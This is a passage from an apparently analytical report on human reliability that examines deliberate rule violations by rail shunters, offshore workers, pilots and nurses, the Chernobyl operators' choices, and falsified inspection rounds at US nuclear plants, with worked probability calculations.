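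According to Reer, the guide defends the search by arguing that skipping it is also a gamble. An analyst who skips it assumes that the available error rates already average over good and bad contexts in the right proportions. If they did, the average would give the correct total but would not show which context was responsible. THERP's figures are mostly for normal conditions, so the assumption looks weak for accidents in which the instruments give misleading readings.

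Suppose, in the earlier illustration, that the analyst found the misleading indication but missed two other contexts, each with a probability of 0.002 and a 0.5 chance of the unsafe act. The true total would be about 0.008. The partial search's estimate of 0.006 would be a quarter too low, much closer than the figure of 0.001 for ordinary conditions, which would be too low by a factor of eight. But if the analyst had instead missed one context with a probability of 0.05 and the same 0.5 chance of the unsafe act, the true total would be about 0.031, and the estimate of 0.006 would be only about a fifth of it.

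A partial search therefore gives something close to a lower limit, provided that the analyst keeps a term for ordinary conditions. MERMOS, a method from the French utility EDF, also adds a residual probability of between 0.00003 and 0.0003 for failures that nobody has imagined. Reer approves of including this residual term but points out that it is easier to postulate than to justify. Its value comes from expert judgement, as do the minimums that analysts set for combinations of errors. It would not have covered either of the missed contexts above.

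On balance, the reply to the objection works for finding weaknesses but mostly fails for calculating an overall probability. A plant that discovers a misleading gauge can install a better one without knowing whether the overall probability is 0.006 or 0.031. But a regulator who has to decide whether that probability is below 0.01 cannot do so from a list of the contexts that analysts happened to find.

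## How often shunters, offshore crews and pilots break rules on purpose

The operators in ATHEANA's scenarios do the wrong thing because they think it is right, but many people at work break rules knowingly, usually to get the job done. This happens often enough for researchers to count it, though the rates they find depend heavily on how they measure it.

### Four kinds of violation

British Rail's shunters coupled wagons together in rail yards. The rule book prohibited them from standing between the wagons while an engine pushed one set against another, so they had to wait until the wagons stopped. But some couplings were too short to reach when the buffers were fully extended, and a shunter could attach them only when the impact briefly compressed the buffers. As Reason explains in *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, the only immediate way to join such wagons was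 to break the rule and stand between them. In British Rail's last years, before 1994, several shunters a year died between the buffers.

This is a situational violation, in which working conditions make it difficult or impossible to do the job by the rules. It is one of four kinds of violation that Reason distinguishes.

A routine violation is a habitual shortcut, most common where nobody punishes it or rewards compliance. For example, nurses on a long-term ward may stop scanning wristbands before giving medicine because they already know the patients.

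An optimising violation serves a personal aim, such as relieving boredom. Some mariners have shown off their ship-handling by sailing closer to an approaching ship than they should, and this has contributed to several collisions.

An exceptional violation happens in a rare or unfamiliar situation. Two people are inspecting an oil pipeline when one jumps into a pit and collapses from hydrogen sulphide fumes. The other has learned in training to radio for help and stay out, but jumps in to help and collapses too. This has happened more than once. (Exceptional violations also played a part at Chernobyl, which has the next section.)

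A violation can change from one kind to another. A shunter who first stood between the wagons because a coupling was short may find that standing there is also quicker with ordinary wagons, and keep doing it. Longer couplings would have prevented the first violation but might do little to stop the habit.

### What workers report about themselves

British Rail commissioned research on rule violations after investigations had implicated them in accidents. For the resulting thesis, *The Role of Procedural Violations in Railway Accidents*, Free (1994) collected shunters' own accounts of how often they broke different rules. According to von der Heyde's (2015) review in *Understanding the determinants of safety-related rule violations*, the shunters said they frequently broke about 15% of the rules, even though they considered this quite risky. The 15% is a share of the rules, so it does not give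 the chance that a shunter will break a particular rule on a particular shift.

Rebecca Lawton's survey of British shunters, published in 1998, may include some of the same people. The shunters mostly saw violations as well-meant attempts to get the work done. Lawton linked situational violations to conditions such as staff shortages and heavy workloads, which an employer can change.

The best-known field study comes from the North Sea. Hudson, Verschuur and colleagues, in *Bending The Rules*, describe how 182 offshore operators and supervisors answered questions about their work and their rule breaking. Four factors together explained 64% of the variance in violating, which means that they accounted for about two-thirds of the differences between respondents:

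- **Expectation:** they expected to have to bend the rules to get the work done.
- **Powerfulness:** they felt skilled and experienced enough to manage without following every procedure.
- **Opportunity:** they saw chances to take shortcuts or do the job in a better way.
- **Planning:** poor preparation left them solving problems as they went along.

Hudson and colleagues also tested the idea that people break rules unless supervisors catch and punish them. That model explained only 20% of the variance. Adding its factors to the four above raised the variance explained from 62% to 67%, so they advise managers to improve planning and procedures before spending more on detection.

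The advice is reasonable, but the 64% describes which workers break rules more than others, not how often any of them do it. The figure could have been the same if every worker on the platforms had broken twice as many rules.

One of the four factors, expectation, is also very close to the behaviour it is supposed to predict. Reason defines it as people's own estimate of how likely they are to do something, such as break a rule. Workers who have just admitted to bending rules will probably also say they expect to bend them again. Part of the 64% may therefore come from people giving consistent answers to one questionnaire.

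The weak result for supervision has an explanation too. Hudson and colleagues say the companies they studied had already largely solved their problems with supervision and punishment. If nearly every platform has attentive supervisors, differences in supervision cannot explain much about who breaks rules, even if people would break many rules without supervisors.

An earlier offshore survey by the same group is more informative about future behaviour. It asked workers whether they had broken rules recently and also looked at whether they would mind doing so:

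| | Would be unhappy about breaking rules | Would have little problem with it |
|---|---|---|
| Had not reported violations | 22.5% | 33.8% |
| Had reported violations | 14.1% | 29.6% |

The largest group had a clean record but no strong objection to breaking a rule. Counting only past violations would group these workers with the 22.5% who were both compliant and reluctant to break rules, although the two groups might behave very differently if they had a good enough reason to break one.

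### What observers and official records find

Airlines can measure rule-breaking more directly than with questionnaires by using a Line Operations Safety Audit, a method developed at the University of Texas. Trained observers sit in the cockpit on ordinary flights and record what the crew does. More than half of the non-compliance they recorded was intentional. This figure is also a share of non-compliance rather than a rate per flight, so it would be the same whether crews departed from the rules ten times per flight or once in ten flights. Still, a model of honest errors alone would leave out most of the departures from procedure that the observers saw.

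According to von der Heyde, the audits also found that crews who broke procedures were about 1.4 times as likely to make errors. Violations and errors therefore tend to occur together, and the combination often causes the harm. A shunter can stand between moving wagons many times without injury, until he stumbles or the engine driver misjudges the speed. Hudson and colleagues point out that people who break a rule nearly always assume everyone else is doing the right thing.

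Official records show far fewer violations. One analysis of American accident and incident files found only 5.5 per million flight hours. Investigators mostly hear about violations that lead to an incident, so this figure is a poor estimate of how often pilots break rules. Even if crews broke a rule only once every thousand flight hours, the true rate would be about 180 times the recorded one.

Studies in other workplaces, which von der Heyde reviews, show how much depends on the rule and on who is counting:

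| What the researchers examined | Result |
|---|---|
| Observed scanning of wristbands in acute care | Nurses skipped it in 53% of cases |
| Observed scanning of wristbands in long-term care | Nurses skipped it in 92% of cases |
| Mineworkers' own accounts | One-third said they did not always follow the rules |
| Tasks in the manufacture of medication | Workers broke rules in 3% of tasks, but in those tasks about 95% of the time |
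| Violations reported by hospital staff | 15 a year before a new reporting form and training, 197 a year five years later |

The manufacturing workers nearly always followed the rules for most tasks and nearly always broke them for a few, so an average violation rate can mislead. If all the tasks were equally frequent, the overall rate would be just under 3%, but hardly any single task would have a rate near that.

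The increase in hospital reports probably reflects how much staff reported more than how they behaved. Staff are unlikely to have broken thirteen times as many rules after a programme meant to make them aware of the problem, so most earlier violations must have gone unreported.

Surveys can also miss violations, even when people answer honestly. Hudson and colleagues suggest that a routine violation can become so familiar that it no longer feels like breaking a rule, so workers may forget to mention the most common violations. Other workers may not report anything that could get them fired.

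Observation doesn't rely on people's memories, but pilots, like the Halden crews, know they are being watched and may behave differently as a result. An observer also has to judge whether a crew skipped a check deliberately or forgot it. The two can look identical, though asking the crew afterwards helps. *Identifying violation-provoking conditions in a healthcare setting* combined observation with interviews of 23 consultant anaesthetists, and found that violations depended on the rule, the anaesthetist and the situation. A study of that size can identify reasons for violations but is too small to give reliable rates.

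### A simulated plant where the shortcut paid better

Ananda von der Heyde, Annette Kluge and their colleagues avoided some of these problems by having software record every violation. Engineering students at the University of Duisburg-Essen played the operator of a simulated waste-water plant. They could start the plant with a safe 11-step procedure or a faster eight-step one. The faster procedure produced more clean water and earned the students more money. The company in the simulation had forbidden this procedure, which could cause a deflagration, a rapid fire just short of an explosion.

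The first experiment varied the stakes. Students read a news report about an earlier accident that had either damaged a plant or slightly injured 20 local residents. While the experimenter was out of the room, they chose once between a safe procedure and a forbidden shortcut. The safe procedure paid about €20, and the shortcut paid up to €25, or €10 if the plant caught fire. The scenario put the risk of fire at 20%, so the shortcut was worth about €22 on average.

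Of the 126 students in the analysis, 37 took the shortcut:

| Consequence in the news report | Students who broke the rule |
|---|---|
| Damaged plant | 23 of 62 (37%) |
| Injured residents | 14 of 64 (22%) |

The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Von der Heyde subtitled the study "It doesn't matter if people are harmed", which is a stronger claim than the data support. The 95% range for the difference, calculated from these counts, is about zero to 31 percentage points, so the risk to residents may have had no effect or may have prevented more than half of the violations. The dissertation also gives averages that imply 30 violations instead of 37, but the conclusion would be much the same.

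Before this experiment, 99 people read the scenarios online and said what they would do. Only 6% of those who read about slightly injured residents said they would take the shortcut. Among the students who had real money to gain, about 20% took it. The two samples differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that stated intentions can be a poor guide to what people do when they are paid to break a rule.

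### Changing the chance of an inspection

In a second experiment, 148 students ran the plant for a simulated year. After 12 weeks the company banned the fast procedure, but the students still chose between the fast and safe procedures in each of the remaining 36 weeks. The fast procedure paid up to €1.00 a week and the safe one up to €0.80. Students who broke the rule in a week with an inspection lost that week's pay.

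All students faced the same inspections, but heard different things about them:

| What students heard about inspections | Average violations in 36 weeks |
|---|---|
| The exact odds, such as 1 plant in 20 | 17.9 |
| That the company was inspecting few, some or many plants | 11.9 |
| Only that inspections were taking place | 10.3 |

The researchers had expected the opposite, because exact odds had made people more honest in earlier experiments on tax evasion. Von der Heyde suggests that people follow the rules when they are unsure of the risk, and that exact odds made the students feel in control of it.

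The pay may also explain part of the result. If the chance of an inspection is a, the shortcut earns (1 − a) × €1.00 on average. It therefore pays better than the safe procedure whenever a is below 20%. The odds changed every 12 weeks, and the students who had some information about them changed their behaviour too:

| Chance of an inspection | Average pay from the shortcut | Violations by students with exact or vague information | Violations by students without information |
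|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | €0.95 | 48% | 29% |
| 25% | €0.75 | 33% | 29% |
| 15% | €0.85 | 43% | 28% |

The informed students broke the rule most often when the shortcut paid the most, but money alone didn't decide their choice. About half still followed the rule when the shortcut was worth 15 cents more, and a third broke it when they could expect to lose 5 cents by doing so.

The students also differed a lot from each other. If everyone who knew the exact odds had had a 50% chance of breaking the rule each week, independently of other weeks, their totals would have had a standard deviation of 3. The actual standard deviation was 10.4, so some students must have taken the shortcut nearly every week and others hardly ever.

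Across the group, students broke the rule in 40% of the weeks just after an inspection and in 36% of other weeks, probably because they assumed another inspection would not follow so soon. The first inspection, however, made them more careful.

A third experiment gave 79 students four inspections each, either all in the first 18 weeks after the ban or all in the last 18. Students inspected early broke the rule an average of 2.4 times in the first period and 5.3 times in the second, after inspections had stopped. Students inspected late broke it 5.8 times in the first period and 4.9 times in the second, a drop that could be due to chance. Over the whole year, the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. But measuring the early group only during its inspections would have underestimated its later violations by more than half.

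These figures come from students in a simulation with no real risk of fire. Von der Heyde warns against relying on the total frequencies and is more confident in the direction of the effects. This seems right, because a real operator has more to lose than a euro and may have had years to learn when inspectors come.

### Weighing costs against benefits

The usual explanation is that people break a rule when they think the benefits outweigh the risks. Reason lists benefits such as saving time, meeting a deadline and showing skill, and risks such as an accident, a punishment or the disapproval of friends. The benefits are usually small but certain and immediate. People often give little weight to the risks, even terrible ones, because the harm is unlikely and a long way off.

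He therefore recommends making compliance more attractive instead of increasing the penalties. The shunters, for example, had wagons that they could not couple by the rules. A longer coupling would have removed their reason to break the rule, but a heavier fine would not have.

A simple formula shows what this account implies for probabilities:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp((cost − benefit) ÷ noise))

Here p is the probability that someone breaks the rule. Noise stands for everything that makes the choice hard to predict, such as mood or misjudging the risk of an inspection. When costs and benefits are equal, p is 0.5. The formula is an illustration, not a finding from any of these studies.

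| Cost minus benefit, in units of noise | Probability of breaking the rule |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0.0009 |
| 5 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.5 |

A change of 7 units raises the probability from 0.0009 to 0.5, a factor of about 550. For rare violations, each unit multiplies the probability by about 2.7, so HEART's largest multiplier for an incentive, 2, corresponds to only 0.7 of a unit. Someone who almost never breaks a rule may therefore break it half the time under a strong enough incentive, with no change in skill or character.

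It is unclear whether real incentives are that strong. In the second experiment, reducing the chance of an inspection from 25% to 5% raised violations from 33% to 48%, a shift of about 0.6 units. A shift of 7 units would be more than ten times as large. But the students stood to gain or lose very little, and because they differed so much, their average violation rate probably responded less sharply than some individuals' rates did.

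The cost-benefit account also explains some violations badly. The pipeline inspector who jumps into the pit is acting on impulse, and a routine violator may no longer be weighing costs and benefits. In the second and third experiments, the researchers displayed the same pay either as a gain (€0.80) or as a loss from the maximum (−€0.20). Students in the second experiment broke the rule 15.4 times on average when they saw a loss and 11.3 times when they saw a gain, which is hard for the account to explain because the money was identical. Part of this difference may be due to the production target, since students in the loss condition could reach theirs only by breaking the rule. The first experiment found no such effect.

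The theory can still hold if the display changed the perceived costs and benefits, which it may well have done. But a person's perceptions could explain almost any choice, which makes the theory hard to refute. To predict a violation rate, an analyst would have to measure those perceptions before people chose.

The effect of skill also varies. Offshore workers who felt highly competent were more likely to bend the rules, while the students who had learned the most about the simulated plant were less likely to. Confidence is not the same as knowledge, and the students who were quick at the safe procedure also had less to gain from the shortcut.

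### Why serious violations are harder to count

Researchers can measure a useful rate for a common violation that people tolerate. They can choose one rule, count the times it applies and record how often people follow it, as the observers of wristband scanning did. The rate should hold on the same ward as long as the reasons for skipping the scan stay roughly the same.

This does not work for something like disabling a safety system to meet a production target. The 148 students in the second experiment made 5,328 choices, enough to estimate a rate of about one in three. But if the true rate of a serious violation were one in 100,000, there would be a 95% chance of seeing none in that many choices. Questionnaires are also little help when people could lose their careers by answering honestly.

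An analyst also can't safely estimate how often people commit rare violations from how often they commit common ones. Nurses who skip a scan when they know the patient do it to save a few seconds, which is very little evidence of what they would do for a large bribe. If an analyst using the formula estimated that a violation's drawbacks outweighed its benefits by 7 units when the true difference was 5, they would underestimate its probability by a factor of about seven. They could not correct this mistake from a record with no violations unless the record covered hundreds of similar opportunities.

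## The safety systems switched off at Chernobyl

Serious violations are usually too rare to count, so researchers have learned much of what they know about them from accidents. James Reason regards Chernobyl as perhaps the best-documented case of exceptional violations. On 26 April 1986, Unit 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test for which its operators had switched off several safety systems. It later emerged that the rules allowed operators to switch off some of these systems, and that disabling them probably had little to do with the explosion.

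An advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) examined the accident twice. The group and a team of Soviet experts agreed on the first account, *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), usually called INSAG-1. Its revision, *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), or INSAG-7, includes a detailed 1991 report by a Soviet commission under N. A. Shteynberg.

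### A test of a safety feature

A reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down. If Chernobyl lost its outside power, diesel generators would power the cooling pumps, but they needed two to three minutes to get going. Engineers hoped the turbine could generate enough electricity for the pumps during that time as it slowed down. A test at Unit 3 in 1982 showed that the generator couldn't power the pumps for long enough, and more tests followed in 1984 and 1985. Unit 4 had entered service in December 1983 without such a test.

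According to the Loss Prevention Bulletin (2016), opinions differ on how risky such a test was. Shteynberg's commission saw nothing wrong with the idea of the test, but thought the written programme was weak on safety measures.

Chernobyl's reactors were RBMKs, a Soviet design in which water boils inside the core. The water absorbs some of the neutrons that keep the reaction going, so when more water turns to steam, the reaction can speed up and produce still more steam. Operators slow the reaction by inserting control rods, which also absorb neutrons.

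The operators tracked a "reactivity margin", the amount of control still in the core, measured as an equivalent number of inserted control rods. The rules required them to get the chief engineer's permission to run the reactor with a margin below 26 rods, and to shut it down immediately at 15.

### The night of the test

The crew began reducing power at 01:06 on 25 April. By 07:10 the margin had fallen to 13.2 rods, but the crew kept the reactor running. They had some reason to doubt the figure, because the computer program had left out 12 rods. The procedures did not cover that case. Shteynberg's commission nevertheless assumed that the crew deliberately broke the rule requiring a shutdown at that margin.

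At 14:00 the crew disconnected the emergency core cooling system, as the test programme required. The controller of the Kiev power grid then asked them to postpone the test. The reactor kept supplying electricity at about half power for another nine hours, and nobody reconnected the emergency cooling during that time.

The crew resumed the power reduction at 23:10. At 00:28, as the crew switched from one automatic control system to another, the reactor's thermal power fell from about 500 megawatts to 30 or less. The test was supposed to take place at 700 megawatts. At low power, xenon builds up in the core and absorbs neutrons, so the crew had to pull out more rods to raise the power again. They reached only 200 megawatts and decided to run the test at that level.

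The test began at 01:23:04. For about half a minute, nothing required intervention. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, for reasons the commission could not establish. Three seconds later, the instruments showed power above 530 megawatts and rising fast. Six seconds after that, a signal indicated that fuel channels had ruptured.

The shutdown itself probably caused much of the surge. Each main control rod had a length of graphite below its absorbing part, and when the rod was fully withdrawn, a column of water 1.25 metres high lay beneath the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction there sped up before the absorbing part of the rod arrived. Full insertion took 18 seconds, which was much too slow.

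The advisory group considers this probably, but not certainly, decisive. Four of the eight main pumps were slowing down with the turbine, and the extra steam from the reduced flow may also have contributed.

### What each act was for

INSAG-7 and the Soviet commission's report make it possible to go through the crew's acts one at a time:

| Act | Goal it served | Forbidden at the time? |
|---|---|---|
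| Running with a margin of 15 rods or fewer | Keeping the reactor going, and later restoring its power | Yes |
| Disconnecting the emergency core cooling | Keeping its water out of the reactor circuit during the test | Disputed |
| Lowering the steam pressure at which the turbine would trip | Apparently, keeping the turbine available at low power | No |
| Leaving a water-level trip at its less sensitive setting | None recorded, but it avoided a shutdown when the level fell | Yes |
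| Blocking the trip that shuts down the reactor when both turbines stop | Disconnecting the last turbine to measure its vibrations | No, at such low power |
| Running all eight main pumps | Cooling the reactor while four of them slowed down | No, but some pumps exceeded their flow limit |
| Testing at 200 megawatts | Completing the test although power would not recover | Not by the plant's rules, but it departed from the test programme |

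The IAEA's advisory group and Shteynberg's commission, writing in the same publication, disagree about whether disconnecting the emergency cooling violated procedures. The advisory group accepts that the chief engineer could authorise the disconnection and had done so. The commission agrees that he could switch off the automatic start, but lists the complete disconnection as a violation of another section of the procedures. A researcher counting the violations that night would still have to decide, with both accounts in hand, which rule took priority.

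The low reactivity margin is hard to classify for a different reason. Running the reactor below the limit may have been a plain violation on the morning of 25 April but closer to a mistake during the test the following night. That morning the crew had a figure below the limit and carried on. During the test they probably had no current figure. Staff at another plant, Smolensk, calculated the value of eight rods after the accident from data on magnetic tape. The advisory group thinks the operator probably knew that the margin was shrinking, but not by how much.

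### The charges that INSAG-7 withdrew

In 1986, the Soviet delegation put most of the blame on the operators, and INSAG-1 largely accepted its account. Physics Today's *Soviets Assess Cause of Chernobyl Accident* (1986) described the Soviet report as very frank and as heavily blaming the reactor staff for numerous violations.

Some of the charges turned out to be wrong. INSAG-1 stated that safety procedures forbade continuous operation below 700 megawatts. That claim came from oral statements by Soviet experts in the week after the meeting, and no such rule existed. INSAG-1 also treated disconnecting the emergency cooling as a violation, and held that the blocked turbine trip would have saved the reactor. The revision concluded that the trip might well have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier, because it would have inserted the same control rods into the same core.

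The group kept the charge about the reactivity margin but judged its significance differently. With so few rods in the core, extra steam had a much stronger effect on the reaction. Inserting the rods from their withdrawn position to shut down the reactor would also increase the power at first. The operators were used to thinking of the margin as a way to keep the power evenly distributed across a very large core, and nobody had told them that the emergency shutdown depended on it.

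The operators could have been told about the effect of the graphite, which tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had revealed in 1983. The chief design organisation informed the other RBMK plants that it intended to limit the number of fully withdrawn control rods, but the limit never reached the operating procedures. The reactivity margin was also hard to monitor, because the equipment that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a value.

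The advisory group still found fault with the operators. It objected most strongly to their changing the test on the spot when they could not restore the planned power. It also criticised them for leaving the emergency cooling off for so many hours of ordinary operation, although this did not affect the accident. Both criticisms seem fair, and neither depends on what the operators knew about graphite.

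### Acts that fitted the goal

In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, Reason argues that everything the operators did in the last half hour was meant to create the conditions for repeated testing of the generator. The operators were in a "double bind" because their task was beyond their experience and they could not carry it out within the rules. Some violations, such as disconnecting the emergency cooling, were part of the plan. Others were needed so that the visiting electrical engineers could repeat the test.

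The Soviet government's 1986 summary gave a similar motive, attributing the staff's behaviour mainly to "an effort to finish the experiment faster", according to the Los Angeles Times (1986), which obtained a copy. The reactor was about to shut down for maintenance, so the crew had little time left. Shteynberg's commission adds that Soviet plants rewarded staff for production, and that workers had a long-standing habit of meeting targets regardless of the consequences.

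Soviet psychologists compared Chernobyl's staff with those of other nuclear plants and found them no better and no worse. This is weak evidence about what another crew would have done that night, but it counts against attributing the accident to a few reckless people. Bley and colleagues point out that accounts of such accidents often make the operators' actions look illogical, which encourages readers to treat the lessons as specific to one plant.

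INSAG-7 weakens part of Reason's account, because the rules allowed some of what he calls violations. It doesn't affect his main point. An operator may switch off the same system for the same reason whether he is following a test plan or bending a rule to complete it.

Reason's description of the violations as "inevitable" is harder to accept. The crew could have abandoned the test when the power collapsed at 00:28, and the advisory group says they should have stopped while someone evaluated the change of plan. They chose to continue, which is easy to understand because stopping would have meant another failed attempt after those of earlier years.

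### One intention and three barriers

Abagyan, Asmolov and colleagues (1986) attribute the accident to "a combination of several unlikely events" in *The Accident at the Chernobyl' Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences*, the report that the Soviet team brought to Vienna. An analyst would see the accident this way if they treated each violation as a separate error and multiplied the probabilities.

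Suppose a plant has three barriers against an accident, and that each is out of action with probability 0.01 because of human error. If the errors are independent, the probability that all three are missing is:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

Now suppose that all three barriers would interrupt a test, and that on a share q of occasions the crew is determined to finish it and switches off all three. The formula used earlier for a crew that sometimes takes a shortcut then gives:

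P(all three missing) = q + (1 − q) × 0.000001

Unless q is extremely small, this is about q. If the crew has that intention once in a hundred tests, the result is 0.01, or ten thousand times the independent figure. A fourth barrier that also got in the way of the test would barely change this result.

THERP can allow for a link between the failures, but its levels of dependence do not solve the problem:

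| Assumption | All three barriers missing |
|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.000001 |
| Low dependence between each failure and the next | 0.000025 |
| High dependence | 0.0025 |
| Complete dependence | 0.01 |
| An intention present in 1 test in 100 | 0.01 |
| An intention present in 1 test in 10 | 0.1 |

The fourth and fifth rows agree only because the example uses 0.01 twice. As in the valve example, complete dependence is not an upper limit for deliberate acts. The last row is ten times higher because the intention has its own frequency, which does not depend on how careful the crew is.

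Separate records for the three barriers would not reveal the problem either. If each barrier is missing 1% of the time, and 90% of those cases come from a crew that has switched off all three, then all three are missing together about 0.9% of the time. An analyst who looked at one barrier at a time would still see three failure rates of 1%, the same as if the errors were independent. To tell the difference, the analyst would have to check whether the barriers tend to be missing on the same days.

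Averages over time mislead in a similar way. Unit 4's emergency cooling was off for a little over 11 hours before the explosion. If that happened once a year, a risk study could record the system as unavailable 0.13% of the time. But the test programmes of 1984, 1985 and 1986 all called for disconnecting it, so the probability that it was off during a test was close to 1, just when operators were most likely to put the reactor into an unfamiliar state.

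The disabled trips and emergency cooling did not cause the explosion at Chernobyl, so the accident is an imperfect example of the three-barrier calculation. The control rods are a better example. Intending only to keep the power up, the crew withdrew most of them. This one action strengthened the effect of steam on the reaction, removed the means of slowing it quickly and made the emergency shutdown hazardous. A model with separate entries for "reaction becomes unstable" and "emergency shutdown fails" would have multiplied their probabilities, even though both depended on where the crew had left the rods.

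### The case for blaming the reactor

Many specialists think the main lesson of Chernobyl is that nobody should have built or licensed such a reactor, and that the violations are secondary.

Shteynberg's commission gives the best argument for this, describing how nearly the same situation could have arisen without any violation. Suppose an RBMK at full power, with a permitted margin of 26 rods, automatically reduced its power after a fault. Under the procedures, operators had to hold it at 200 to 300 megawatts. Within about an hour, xenon build-up could have brought the margin below 15 rods, and the shutdown that the rules then required could have set off a similar surge.

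After the accident, engineers redesigned the rods, added 24 fast-acting ones, doubled the minimum margin to 30 rods and banned steady operation below 700 megawatts. The commission also argues that these changes do not fit an official account that blamed the staff. This argument is less convincing, since it is sensible to make a reactor safer whoever caused the accident. But designers had proposed several of the changes years earlier, so it is hard to argue that they couldn't have foreseen the danger.

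In *Why INSAG has still got it wrong* (1995), Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's deputy chief engineer, rejects even the revised account, including its claim that the high flow of cooling water helped make the reactor unstable. Dyatlov had gone to prison for his part in the accident, so he had an interest in blaming the design. But the commission gives him some support on the cooling water, since it thought that running eight pumps had, if anything, held back the surge.

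The IAEA's advisory group came to put much more of the blame on the reactor's design, but not all of it. It noted that the way the crew had arranged the rods would have compromised the emergency shutdown even without the graphite. The World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, a summary by the industry's trade body, also blames both a flawed design and inadequately trained staff.

The reactor's design explains the explosion better than the crew's decisions do. Without the faults in the rods and the strong effect of steam, those decisions would probably have led to another disappointing test. Another design fault was that the reactor relied on its operators to obey a rule and shut it down when the operating reactivity margin fell to 15 rods. No automatic system did this, and the commission says the designers left it to the operators out of "deep faith" in their reliability. A risk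 study of such a plant would need the probability that a crew in the middle of an important job would stop when the rule required it, and the available human error probabilities did not include one.

An automatic trip helps only if the crew cannot switch it off. After the accident, Soviet plants introduced a two-key system for bypassing the emergency protection, presumably so that nobody could do it alone. That should work well against one impatient operator, but much less well against a crew like the one at Unit 4, where a whole shift took part in the test and the person with the second key would probably have wanted to finish it too.

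## Falsified inspection rounds, the Doel 4 sabotage and failures hidden from the checker

A second person can stop a violation only if they find out about it. At American nuclear plants in the early 1990s, supervisors often relied entirely on forms their staff had filled in to know what those staff had inspected.

The Seabrook plant in New Hampshire had 31 auxiliary operators, who walked around looking for stopped fans, leaking pipes and gauges outside their normal range. The NRC's *Report No. 50-443/92-08* (1992) describes five rounds, each with 40 to 50 items to check every four hours. On the "roving" round, which was mostly outdoors, operators usually left the bulky forms behind and filled them in from memory.

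On 1 March 1992 a shift superintendent had to do a quarterly check that his staff were doing their work. He compared one operator's form with the security department's computer record of which doors each card had opened. The operator had marked areas as inspected without entering them, and confirmed this when asked.

Seabrook had started these quarterly checks after two technicians falsified records about two and a half years earlier, but let each manager decide how to do them. Investigators found false signatures going back at least to January 1991, so more than a year of quarterly checks had missed them.

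### How many rounds were missing

Within days, investigators found 23 people who had missed at least one area on the roving round in January and February 1992. By mid-March they had established that at least 11 people had signed false forms over a longer period, and that seven were responsible for most of the missed inspections. Dividing the 23 by the 31 auxiliary operators would not give a valid rate, because licensed reactor operators sometimes did the rounds too.

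Calculating a failure rate requires a count of missed visits, not of people, but these figures allow a rough minimum. Five of the 23 people had each missed six or more items and the other 18 had each missed at least one, which makes at least 48 in total. The investigators were checking the doors of four buildings, and the round required about 360 visits to each in those 60 days, or 1,440 in all. If each missed item was a missed visit to one of these buildings, operators skipped at least 3% of the visits. That is about three times THERP's figure for leaving out a step of a long written procedure. Some of the 48 were honest omissions, but the true total was probably well above 48.

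*Operations Department Assessment* (1992), by the review team of New Hampshire Yankee, which ran Seabrook, sorts the operators into three groups. Some knowingly left out parts of their rounds with no excuse. Others had persuaded themselves that idle equipment did not need a look every four hours, or had forgotten an area. The rest completed their rounds. The omissions depended mostly on who was on duty, and the team found only a weak link with the time of day. It also found that operators had missed six inspections required by the plant's operating licence.

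Many of the operators did not regard a log as a procedure, and some said they would never intentionally violate a procedure. The review team also checked the executives' door records and found that they had not made the plant tours the company's president had asked for.

### What other plants found

Other companies started comparing their door records with their logs. According to the NRC's *Falsification of Plant Records* (1992), the first random checks at Haddam Neck found nothing wrong, but those at Millstone and Oyster Creek found that several operators had logged rounds they had not completed. At Vogtle, two technicians had made up calibration data for part of the system that shuts down the reactor.

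Inspectors then checked plants across the country. NRC's *Verification of Plant Records* (1993) reports that about 30 sites each had at least one discrepancy between door records and logs. This count doesn't give a general rate of falsification, because some plants had many more card-operated doors than others, and some examined far more records after finding a first problem.

Some discrepancies had more innocent explanations. Some operators thought their signature meant only that somebody had done the round. At one plant, operators could not reasonably have finished the rounds in the time allowed, partly because they had to change protective clothing so often. That is a situational violation, like the shunters' short couplings. Several plants also found that operators did the first tour of a shift carefully and the second much less carefully.

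The most detailed figures come from Rancho Seco, a closed reactor in California, and NRC's *Report No. 50-312/93-02* (1994) sets them out. An inspector noticed that one radiation technician had received a much lower dose than colleagues doing similar work. The plant then used door records to work out how long each technician spent on the night-shift survey of the auxiliary building's lowest level:

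| Technician | Average time in the area |
|---|---|
| E | 37 min 40 s |
| D | 37 min 12 s |
| B | 22 min 20 s |
| A | 13 min 56 s |
| C | 1 min 18 s |

Technician C had handed in 17 completed surveys after spending between 41 seconds and two and a half minutes in the area. He said that he had done the surveys on other days and written down the official due dates. The plant checked the weeks before and after one of those dates and found visits of 25 seconds and about six minutes, so his explanation could not be true.

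None of HEART's error-producing conditions explains this very well. Technician C told the inspectors that nobody had pressed him to take shortcuts, and that routine surveys took only two or three hours of a 12-hour shift. His day-shift surveys were satisfactory, and the bad ones were all on nights and weekends.

The plant also sampled two days of rounds by 16 of its operators. On eight of the 32 operator-days (25%), the operator missed all or nearly all of the areas that the door computer could monitor. By December 1992, two months into the investigation, operators were making almost all the expected visits. The sample is small, but the drop in missed visits is what one would expect if operators had chosen to skip many of the rounds they missed.

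A statement quoted by the safety consultant Paradies (2018) describes an NRC investigation, completed in 2017, of at least 13 operators who had entered data in an electronic log for rounds they had not completed. This happened multiple times over three months.

### Recovery credit when someone hides the failure

In the earlier valve example, a checker who misses one honest error in ten reduces the failure rate from 0.003 to 0.0003. The calculation changes if some people skip the step on purpose and falsify the record. Let q be the share of occasions on which this happens, h the chance of an honest omission, m the chance that the checker misses an honest omission, and d the chance that the checker misses a hidden one:

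P(failure remains after the check) = (1 − q) × h × m + q × d

If the checker only reads the form, d is close to 1. With h at 0.003 and m at 0.1, the results are:

| Hidden skips (q) | Failures before the check | Failures after the check | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003 | 0.0003 | 10 times |
| 0.0001 | 0.0031 | 0.0004 | 7.8 times |
| 0.001 | 0.0040 | 0.0013 | 3.1 times |
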